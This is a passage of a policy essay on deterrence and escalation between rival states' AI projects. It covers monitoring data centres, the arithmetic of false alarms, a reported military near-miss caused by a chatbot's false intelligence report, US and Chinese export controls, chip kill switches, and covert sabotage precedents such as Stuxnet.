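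Governments today regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as an act of war. The RAND paper calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this description better fits the bid for dominance, and that the state threatening sabotage is defending itself. They expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a firebreak depends on custom, and current custom protects data centres from attack.

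The RAND researchers also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, but reply that any race to superintelligence would carry the same danger, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of the forecast but a weaker defence of the recommendation, because governments that followed the advice would be leaving their projects exposed and telling each other that sabotage was acceptable.

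Some critics would prefer to give rivals less reason to escalate. Mueller, one of the three RAND authors, has since co-written *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. That is close to the opposite of keeping projects vulnerable. MIRI wants to keep deterrence but draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in one place. Outsiders can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities, but an early line would also mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

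## Monitoring, and the line between watching and interfering

A state has no reason to act against a rival AI project until it believes the project is dangerous, so every ladder either starts with monitoring or assumes it. Monitoring means learning what the project is doing through espionage, satellites, inspections or disclosure. Some parts of a project are very hard to hide from a rival, and others are easy to hide.

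### What shows from outside

Big data centres are the hardest to hide. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit of computing power, draws 700 watts, about as much as the average American home. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much power as a small city and gives off a distinctive pattern of heat. Public satellite images already show the transmission lines that feed aluminium smelters, which need comparable amounts of power.

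Outsiders can learn a good deal from such clues without spies. *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, covers a site in Inner Mongolia. The group estimates from satellite images, the cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on Huawei's chips that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. It expects the computing power to reach 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

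Smaller sites are much harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so a ten-megawatt site would hold fewer than 8,000. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above ten megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a small data centre's power use looks much like that of a large hospital, a hotel or a cold-storage warehouse. Analysts would also need the electricity company's help to measure it, which a rival state is unlikely to allow. A developer could try to spread 100,000 chips over thirteen or more small sites, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at training models this way. A state could also generate the power itself, since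 the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than 100 megawatts of electricity.

Purchases leave a trail too, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. Staff may leak, talk to spies or become whistleblowers. Chinese firms release many of their models openly, so anyone can test them, but a developer chooses what to release and when.

None of this shows what the chips are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers. Measuring power draw might distinguish developing a model from running one for customers, but it wouldn't show how capable the model was. Algorithmic advances and models that a developer keeps to itself are also hard to detect, because they may be known to only a few people and stored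 on only a few machines. Intent is even harder to detect, because a company can switch chips from answering customers to running automated AI researchers without altering the building.

### Arnold's objection to MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM cannot work reliably unless the United States and China can see each other's progress, and that they mostly can't. He worries about two kinds of mistake. In a false negative, American agencies would miss something important, such as a powerful new model design, and China would get superintelligence first. In a false positive, they would see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead. Washington would then sabotage a harmless project, and China might retaliate.

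Arnold thinks MAIM relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress, when better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 with much less money and hardware than leading American models required. This is good evidence that chip counts can mislead, but weaker evidence that a state could reach superintelligence unnoticed, because R1 matched the leading American models but did not surpass them.

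Arnold thinks China has had an easier time monitoring its rival so far, because security at American labs is lax and Chinese firms have close ties to a state that watches its own citizens far more freely than the American government does. On the other hand, China would have to follow at least a dozen American labs, many with several sites. Either state might also spread false information to make its project look less advanced and so avoid sabotage. A government that knows this has reason to distrust reassuring evidence about its rival.

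The result could be a spiral in which each government considers attacking first because it fears the other will attack on suspicion of a breakthrough. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Here estimates of AI progress, rather than bombers, would drive the fear.

Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they gave RAND, that the danger comes from the race, not MAIM. That doesn't help a government decide when to act. A more useful reply is that the activity MAIM is mainly meant to deter may be easy to notice. Hendrycks has written that rivals could detect a recursion involving thousands of AI systems. They could probably detect the chips, but it would be much harder to tell whether the systems running on them were doing AI research or writing ordinary software. MIRI thinks the distance from acceptable work of that kind to a decisive advantage could be extremely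 short.

Inspection would help more. The original MAIM proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), suggests that the threat of a maiming attack would give a state the leverage to demand it. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat needs a red line that the coercing state can monitor, but the state can't monitor it until the threat has secured inspections. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, though the target would have good reason to resist blackmail. The problem may be less severe than MIRI suggests, because a threat based on rough intelligence could still persuade a rival to disclose something. A state under false suspicion would gain the most from allowing inspections, if it could do so without revealing its trade secrets.

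Monitors could also track something simpler than capability. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) pointed out that a more precise red line tends to track the real danger less closely. One former researcher at a leading lab called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A limit on chips, which MIRI favours, is trustworthy in this way, but a developer could stay within it while learning to do far more with the same number of chips.

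Under MAIM, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the main projects would also need enough security to keep their models from non-state groups, but not so much that rival governments could no longer see the projects' progress and sabotage them. Security teams would probably find it hard to meet both requirements.

### What one alarm is worth

Even a good indicator raises false alarms, and if dangerous projects are rare, most of its alarms may be false. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of rival projects are dangerous, and that an indicator, such as a sudden jump in power use, catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of a hypothetical 1,000 projects, 50 are dangerous and 950 are not. The indicator flags 40 of the dangerous projects and 95 of the harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged project is dangerous is 40 in 135, or about 30%.

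The table shows what happens if the state waits for more alarms, each from an independent indicator with the same error rates.

| Alarms required | Dangerous projects flagged (of 50) | Harmless projects flagged (of 950) | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two | 32 | About 10 | 77% |
| Three | About 26 | About 1 | 96% |

Waiting for more alarms makes a mistaken attack less likely but lets more of the dangerous projects through. A state that requires two alarms misses 18 of the 50, and one that requires three misses nearly half.

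The 77% also depends on the alarms being independent, which they often won't be. A large new cloud data centre would raise both power use and heat, so it could set off both alarms without being dangerous. If half of the 95 harmless projects that set off the first alarm also set off the second, the chance of real danger after two alarms is only about 40%. The result also depends on the assumption that 5% of projects are dangerous, and nobody knows the true share. If it were only 1%, the chance of real danger after a single alarm would be about 7%.

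On the original numbers, one alarm could not justify a strike on a data centre, because seven times out of ten the strike would hit a project that hadn't crossed the line. It could justify steps that do little harm if mistaken, such as watching more closely, asking the rival for an explanation, or perhaps imposing a restriction that is easy to lift. Two independent alarms make a much better case for interfering with the project, but nearly one attack in four would still be a mistake, which is a high error rate if the attack is an act of war against a nuclear power.

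A frightened government may calculate differently. Let p be the chance that the project is dangerous, L the loss from leaving a dangerous project alone, and H the harm from attacking a harmless one. If the attack is sure to work and no other consequences matter, attacking is better than doing nothing whenever pL exceeds (1 − p)H. After one alarm, this is true if L is more than about 2.4 times H. If L is more than 19 times H, attacking is better even without an alarm. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to bring permanent domination might easily think L is that large, which is why Arnold says the harm from a false negative becomes existential. The formula leaves out the risk that an attack fails or starts a war even when the project is dangerous. It also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which is usually the best choice if there is time.

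### The report about the Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, the US military nearly acted on a false alarm of this kind, though the target was a ship unconnected to any AI project. CNN disclosed the case in September. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

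*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard-format intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war".

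The story rests on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter relies on press reports and adds no new evidence, as IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) shows. The senators also want an inquiry into reports that an AI targeting system used outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. Nobody can know whether boarding the ship would have led to war, but interfering with a nuclear power's shipping on false evidence is dangerous.

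If CNN's account is right, the second use of AI was especially harmful because it made one chatbot's mistake look like an ordinary intelligence product without adding any evidence. A reader could easily have taken it for the considered view of several people. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI in intelligence and other systems could give leaders false confidence in what they think they know. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that the chatbot nearly misled the military even though it was under direct human supervision.

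The false report about the ship came from an analyst in the American command itself, so the mistake did not require an enemy's deception. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, had warned in August 2026 that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, as reported in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026).

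The officials who stopped the boarding had time to review the underlying intelligence, and a ship's cargo can be physically inspected. A report that a rival's model had begun to improve itself would be harder to check, and officials might think they had less time to try.

### Espionage as a firebreak

The lowest point at which escalation might stop is between watching a project and interfering with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts a threshold here, with espionage below it and covert sabotage and the theft of model weights above it. States have long tolerated espionage. In September 2026, for example, Reuters reported that Chinese intelligence had worked with the shipping company COSCO for decades, and an official described equipment that gathered information on military communications and encryption. As is usual in such cases, China's embassy in Washington and the company both denied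 it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026).

Spying by computer makes the line harder to see. An intruder who can read a rival's files may also be able to delete or corrupt them, so a target that discovers the intrusion can't tell whether its purpose was spying or sabotage. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, called this the cybersecurity dilemma, after the older "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe. A government may break into a rival's network only to check for threats to itself, and the rival may reasonably prepare for an attack. Access also takes time to obtain, so states want it well before they need it, and an intrusion looks the same to the target whether or not the government behind it has decided on sabotage.

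Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, give targets reason to worry by counting both spying and preparing to disrupt as routine agency work. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions gathering information about rival developers' scientists in a passage on expanding a state's arsenal of cyberattacks. A Chinese official who read that passage would be unlikely to see American spying on Chinese labs as mere observation.

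The line between spying and sabotage has two strengths under the four-part test for a firebreak. Copying a file differs in kind from destroying it, and custom firmly supports treating the two differently. But Arnold notes that, although the Cold War superpowers allowed each other some leeway to spy, botched missions sometimes brought them close to dangerous escalation. He adds that a state watching a rival's progress towards superintelligence could use what it learned to get there first. Few stolen secrets have threatened to decide a whole rivalry, and governments may be less tolerant of thefts that could.

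The line between watching and interfering is hard to define. Under a rule of "look, but change nothing", even an intruder who only wants to watch may have to break the rule to get in and stay hidden. The rule also doesn't settle whether a state may keep access that it could later use for sabotage. And it would permit stealing model weights, since copying them changes nothing on the victim's computers.

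The line between watching and interfering fails when the target can't tell which one is happening. The target won't notice a successful spy, and if it detects an unsuccessful one, it may find evidence of access but not of purpose. This gives the target its own false-alarm problem. Most intruders are presumably only spying, so a government that treated each one as a saboteur would usually be wrong, but it might not want to take the chance in the middle of an important training run.

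Limiting monitoring to observation from outside would make a better firebreak. A camera in orbit cannot corrupt a training run, so the target doesn't have to guess whether it will be used for sabotage. This limit also has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of checking compliance. But a state that kept to this limit would see only buildings, power lines and heat. To learn what the models inside could do, it would still need a spy or the rival's permission to inspect.

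## Denial of chips, tools, models and services

Denial means withholding the chips, tools, models or services that a rival project needs, without interfering with the project directly. The coercing state acts on its own territory or through its own law, mostly by telling companies whom they may serve. The MAIM ladder omits denial, but the United States and China have practised it on each other since October 2022, so there is a public record of how a target responds.

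### How withholding slows a project

A ban on chip exports limits how many chips a project can add but leaves it the chips it already has, so the effect appears over months and depends on how fast the project was growing. If a developer's computing power would have doubled every year and a ban cuts it by a fraction f, the developer falls log₂(1/(1 − f)) years behind. A cut of a third delays it by about seven months, and a cut of half delays it by a year. The delay stays the same if growth then continues at the old pace.

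Controls on chipmaking tools slow the growth of computing power itself. If the same developer's computing power doubled only every eighteen months, it would have four times its original power after three years instead of eight. It would be a year behind, and the gap would still be widening. But these controls take years to have much effect, because factories keep running the machines they own. Withdrawing services makes them work faster, since the machines need spare parts and specialist engineers. In October 2022 Washington barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and equipment suppliers pulled staff out within days.

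Limits on cloud access work fastest. A developer that rents chips abroad loses access to them as soon as the provider closes its account, though it may find another provider.

Location checks make chip smuggling harder, though they don't slow a project directly. A server at a known location queries a chip, and the time the chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A server in Malaysia could therefore confirm that a chip sold there is not in Beijing. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, proposed requiring such checks for exported AI chips.

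AI companies can also deny rivals access to their models. A developer can train its model to imitate a stronger one by using large numbers of the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. American companies try to prevent this by refusing Chinese customers and closing suspicious accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy those models. Such measures can slow only developers that are behind, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. They also can't stop a developer from using answers it has already collected.

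### The rules in force

The United States controls chips through a system of licences with many exceptions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. In guidance of 31 May, the bureau confirmed that the requirement applies wherever the company operates (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It also said that data centres acting in good faith need not stop using chips they already held.

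Some of those licences became easier to get in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

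The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a Chinese-owned company a "significant" volume of computing power. A data centre that starts serving such a company after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but exempts American-owned companies there if the exporter reports the sale.

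The threshold for "significant" is fairly low. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, which draw about one megawatt. That is far too few for a frontier training run, and a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites.

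The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. Chinese firms may also still rent chips in data centres inside the United States, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). This leaves a gap, but the US government can monitor customers of those data centres, and cut them off, more easily than customers of data centres in Johor.

No equivalent control covers the models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added one for the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the government never enforced the framework, and the November rule formally rescinded it. For chipmaking tools, the main recent text is the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended American controls to more equipment made abroad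 with American technology.

China's controls apply mostly to materials. Since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including two that matter for high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing announced much broader controls that October but has suspended them until 10 January 2027. The suspension also covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). A ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on hold until 27 January, but Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on sales to American military users remains.

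### Did denial bring retaliation?

The table sets the main American steps beside the Chinese response that came next. Timing alone doesn't prove that one caused the other.

| Date | American step | Chinese response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on AI chips, chipmaking tools and support staff | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | Two months |
| October 2023 | Wider controls on chips | Export licences for graphite | Three days |
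| December 2024 | Wider controls on tools and memory chips | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | One day |
| April 2025 | Tariffs | Export licences for seven rare earths | Two days |
| September 2025 | Restrictions extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Rare-earth controls extended to some goods made abroad | About ten days |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access to chips | Protest and a threat of countermeasures | One day |

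In the first three rows, China appears to escalate from a legal complaint to licence requirements and then to a ban. The fourth row doesn't fit this pattern, because China introduced the rare-earth licences in response to tariffs. From then on, the dispute over chips is hard to separate from the wider trade war.

China has mostly responded to denial by withholding goods for which it was the stronger supplier, but it has also used other trade measures. Yu (2026), in *China hits back at US with countermeasures*, reported that in August 2026, after a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies, Beijing tightened export controls on drones, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list. None of these responses involved force. However, covert retaliation such as hacking would not appear in a record like this, because the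 government responsible would try to hide it.

Both sides also de-escalated after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan in the autumn of 2025. Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and Beijing suspended the October rare-earth controls. Two months later, Washington eased its controls on H200-class chips. A government can pause an export control by issuing a short notice, an advantage few other rungs have.

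The November 2026 rule strained this truce. Stan describes an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off new technology curbs while China kept critical minerals flowing. The new rule seems to break the American side of it. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the gallium ban expire on 27 November. Instead, five days after the rule took effect, it extended the suspension by two months, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported.

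A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that the extension showed goodwill. It may also have been a way to keep the threat available. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off, and both Chinese suspensions expire before then. Beijing can therefore see how the Americans handle the licences before it decides whether to retaliate. Trump and Xi were cordial when they met again in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, but the disputes over chips remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Less than three weeks of restraint is too little to show that China has decided against retaliating.

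The area that the controls cover has grown fairly steadily, and widening the area was one of Kahn's three ways of escalating. American rules have long applied to some foreign-made goods containing American technology. In October 2025 China copied the idea for goods containing its rare earths. The November rule goes further into third countries and includes a warning that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or lose their own access to chips. China's foreign ministry called this "long-arm jurisdiction", as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026).

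### Does denial belong on the ladder?

The argument for leaving denial off the ladder is that no state has a general duty to sell its best technology to a rival, so refusing to sell is what lawyers call a retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act. Denial also destroys nothing, and the state that imposed it can lift it. Western governments coordinated a technology embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom from 1949 until after the Cold War, and Moscow never treated the embargo as an act of war.

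But Kahn put retorsions on his ladder, at rung 7, so a lawful act can still be a step on the ladder, though a low one. Denial also resembles the embargo at rung 20 because its pressure continues every day. The classic warning is the oil embargo against Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, and when Washington cut it off that summer, Japanese leaders could estimate when their reserves would run out. They attacked in December, partly because they expected to be weaker every month they waited.

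China's position is much less desperate than Japan's was. Chips keep working for years, and China makes its own, though fewer and less efficient ones than its rival. Japan could hope to seize oilfields in South-East Asia, but force would be a poor way for China to get more chips, because Taiwan's factories would probably not survive an invasion in working order. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the factories' most advanced machines could be disabled remotely if China invaded.

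The comparison with Japan is stronger if the target believes that superintelligence is near. A government that regards AI as one industry among many would see a chip ban as an expensive nuisance, but one that thinks whoever gets there first will dominate everyone else could see a seven-month delay as permanent defeat. The wording of the American rule may add to that fear. Under a presidential order, the November rule replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout, so on its face it aims to keep Chinese companies from training "advanced SI models". According to a footnote, only the name has changed, but that might not reassure officials in Beijing who are already anxious.

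Denial belongs on the ladder under RAND's definition of escalation because China clearly treats new controls as significant. How high it belongs depends mainly on what the target thinks it is losing. China's conduct so far suggests placing it near rung 7. China has protested, retaliated in trade and then bargained, which is how a government behaves when it does not think its survival is at immediate risk.

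### A substitute for sabotage, or a reason for it?

Supporters of denial can argue that it makes harsher measures unnecessary. A project short of chips reaches any dangerous capability later, which gives both governments more time to gather evidence and negotiate. Denial also lets the coercing state offer to lift a control in return for inspections.

This argument applies to the state doing the denying. American controls may reduce Washington's need to sabotage Chinese projects, but they do not slow American projects, and they widen the American lead. Under MAIM, the trailing state has the motive to sabotage the leader. If a lack of chips keeps China from catching up, slowing American projects becomes one of its few remaining options. Denial would lower the danger on both sides only if the coercing state also restrained itself or shared enough of the benefits that the target could tolerate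 being second.

Denial also gives the target a reason to become self-sufficient. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told big technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that Washington still allowed them to have. Beijing apparently wanted to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers rather than rely on a supply that Washington could cut off. China's push for self-sufficiency predates the American controls, since it set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, but the controls made the policy much easier to argue for.

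Stan cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power comes from the source the November rule targets. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip research firm SemiAnalysis says Chinese labs may respond by training at home and using foreign data centres only to run finished models. The firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, nearly nine times the power that Epoch AI estimates for the computers at Huawei's Horinger site.

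If training moves to China, Washington will lose some of its ability to monitor it. The operator of a Malaysian data centre that depends on American chips has to check who its customers are and has a strong reason to answer questions about them, whereas an operator in Inner Mongolia has no such duty or incentive. Washington will also have fewer threats to make, because it cannot cut off a service that the target no longer uses.

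Four years of export controls have not led to open force, which counts against the more alarming predictions. But they also provide little evidence that denial prevents sabotage, since there is no sign that Washington was about to sabotage a Chinese project and held back because of the controls.

### Refusing to supply and reaching in

The line between refusing to supply a rival and acting inside its territory does fairly well on the four-part test for a firebreak. Withholding a chip differs in kind from breaking one. Governments publish their export controls, so the target can see them. The line is also well established by custom, as CoCom shows. However, it is hard to define, because a modern chip or machine often stays connected to its seller for years after the sale.

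American rules have so far stopped short of disabling chips that are already abroad. A data centre that keeps serving Chinese companies without a licence will instead "face future export restrictions", meaning it will get no new chips.

A remote disabling function would make that possible. Suppose an American company has lawfully sold 50,000 chips to a Chinese developer, and Washington orders it to shut them down during a training run. No one enters China or physically destroys anything, and the American government might describe the order as ending a service. But the developer has lost equipment it owned, in China, at a time chosen by a foreign government. The effect is very close to that of an overt cyberattack, and may be worse, since the same order could also stop chips that run hospitals or banks.

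A chip's design affects whether disabling it after sale is closer to refusing to supply or to sabotage. A chip could be designed to run only while it holds a licence that the seller renews every few months. If the buyer knew this when it signed the contract, letting the licence lapse is much more like refusing to supply, and the buyer has had time to prepare. Triggering a hidden function without warning is sabotage, however it is classified under the law of the seller's country.

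Smuggled chips are a special case because outsiders might think it fair to disable them. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Ukraine and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found it had been locked remotely. Hardly anyone saw that as an attack on Russia. Beijing may still object to the disabling of chips that reached China illegally, particularly if a Chinese company bought them in good faith under Chinese law.

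Suspicion that chips contain a kill switch can do damage even if they don't. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians had called for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or back doors, and that building them in would help hackers. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, because anyone who obtained the means to disable chips in China could probably use it on the same models in the United States.

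A location check raises the same worry in a milder form, because it only reports where a chip is and so is closer to monitoring than to interference. But the buyer has to trust that a chip that responds to location queries from abroad will not also accept other commands from abroad. An open design that Chinese engineers could inspect would help. A public American commitment never to disable chips it had lawfully allowed to be sold would also help, but Washington has not made one.

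## Covert sabotage and the restraint that secrecy allows

In covert sabotage, a state damages a rival's project and either hides the damage or lets it show but denies responsibility. A target that doesn't know about the damage cannot respond, and one that doesn't believe the denial may still choose not to.

### Bad luck or sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* points out that frontier training runs do not turn out the same way twice, and that their outcomes are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. This would make sabotage hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure.

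Ordinary faults also provide cover for sabotage, since a few extra failures would be hard to notice among them. While training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and attributed most of them to hardware.

A disappointing result is even harder to interpret. Suppose a developer forecasts its new model's score on a test, and chance alone makes such forecasts miss by a standard deviation of s. If sabotage lowers the score by s, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about one time in six. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, the developer would need about four equally damaged runs before the average shortfall reached two standard errors, a common rough standard for ruling out chance. At one run a year, that would take four years.

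The same arithmetic limits how much a saboteur can do unnoticed. Chance produces a shortfall of 3s only about once in 700 runs, so a loss that large would probably start an investigation. Developers also compare a run with smaller ones as it proceeds, which makes s smaller than an outsider might think. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) describes a similar argument by the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer that cyber operations have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. Maschmeyer later added secrecy to the list. Covert sabotage therefore seems best suited to small delays, but a state that feared superintelligence would want a large one. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, replies that operations have been modest only because states have not yet had more at stake. A government that expected a rival to dominate it permanently might take more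 risks.

### Stuxnet

The best-documented precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The US government feared that enrichment would lead to a bomb. Israel was pressing for an air strike, and negotiations might not have reassured it. President George W. Bush reportedly asked his staff for a third option. The worm made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the control room showed normal readings, and, according to Aanonsen, the plant's managers blamed human error.

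Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred that the machines had broken. This model often broke, but the losses were higher than they expected. Even after the Stuxnet worm became public, outside specialists had to separate its effects from ordinary breakdowns.

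The article *Stuxnet* reports that American officials claimed the worm had delayed Iran's nuclear program by eighteen months to two years. The number of broken centrifuges suggests a much shorter delay. Natanz had about 9,000 centrifuges of this type, according to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict. If 1,000 of them had stood idle for a whole year, Iran would have lost a ninth of a year's output, or about six weeks. The officials could still be right if Iran also held back other machines while it looked for the fault, but they had an interest in claiming success.

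Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. This growth shows that the Stuxnet worm didn't cripple the programme. It doesn't prove that Stuxnet failed, because a stockpile grows as long as the plant produces anything, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the attack. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and suggests that Iran may have gained on balance. That is possible, since a victim that discovers an attack learns where its defences are weak.

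The operation may have been more valuable politically than technically, because it let Washington offer Israel an alternative to an air strike. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, concludes from the case that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is working. A government that still wants to act, but fears that open force would start a wider war, looks for a smaller measure.

The secret lasted until June 2010, when a small Belarusian antivirus firm found the worm while investigating an Iranian customer's computer that kept restarting. That November, Iran's president admitted that the worm had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Iran did not retaliate with open force, but in Aanonsen's account it carried out a destructive cyberattack of its own in 2012, by which time analysts were describing a cyber arms race.

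### Sabotage that stayed hidden

A closer precedent for AI became public only in 2026. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage program from 2005 that secretly falsified the results of high-precision calculations. It was built to spread through a facility so that different computers would produce the same wrong answer. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) reports that researchers at Symantec and Carbon Black concluded in May that it targeted simulations used to design nuclear weapons. According to Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), it was probably American and was deployed against Iran.

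The victim of such a program, like an AI developer, has only a computed result to examine and no broken machine. SentinelOne notes that checking a calculation on a separate, uninfected system would expose the tampering. A frontier developer could check parts of its work this way, but it might not be able to afford to repeat a whole training run.

Fast16 is good evidence that a state can keep this kind of sabotage out of public view for two decades. Nobody has publicly identified a weapons project that it delayed, so it is poor evidence that the sabotage works. It also can't have deterred anyone who didn't know about it.

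### Silence as a firebreak

In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson developed the main theory of why secrecy limits escalation. According to Lawfare's review, he thinks limited wars are hard to control because hawks at home can force leaders to respond aggressively to a provocation, and because adversaries tend to assume the worst about each other's intentions. Keeping an intervention covert helps with both problems, since the hawks don't know about it, and a rival that does know can see that the intervening state cares enough to act but is avoiding an open challenge.

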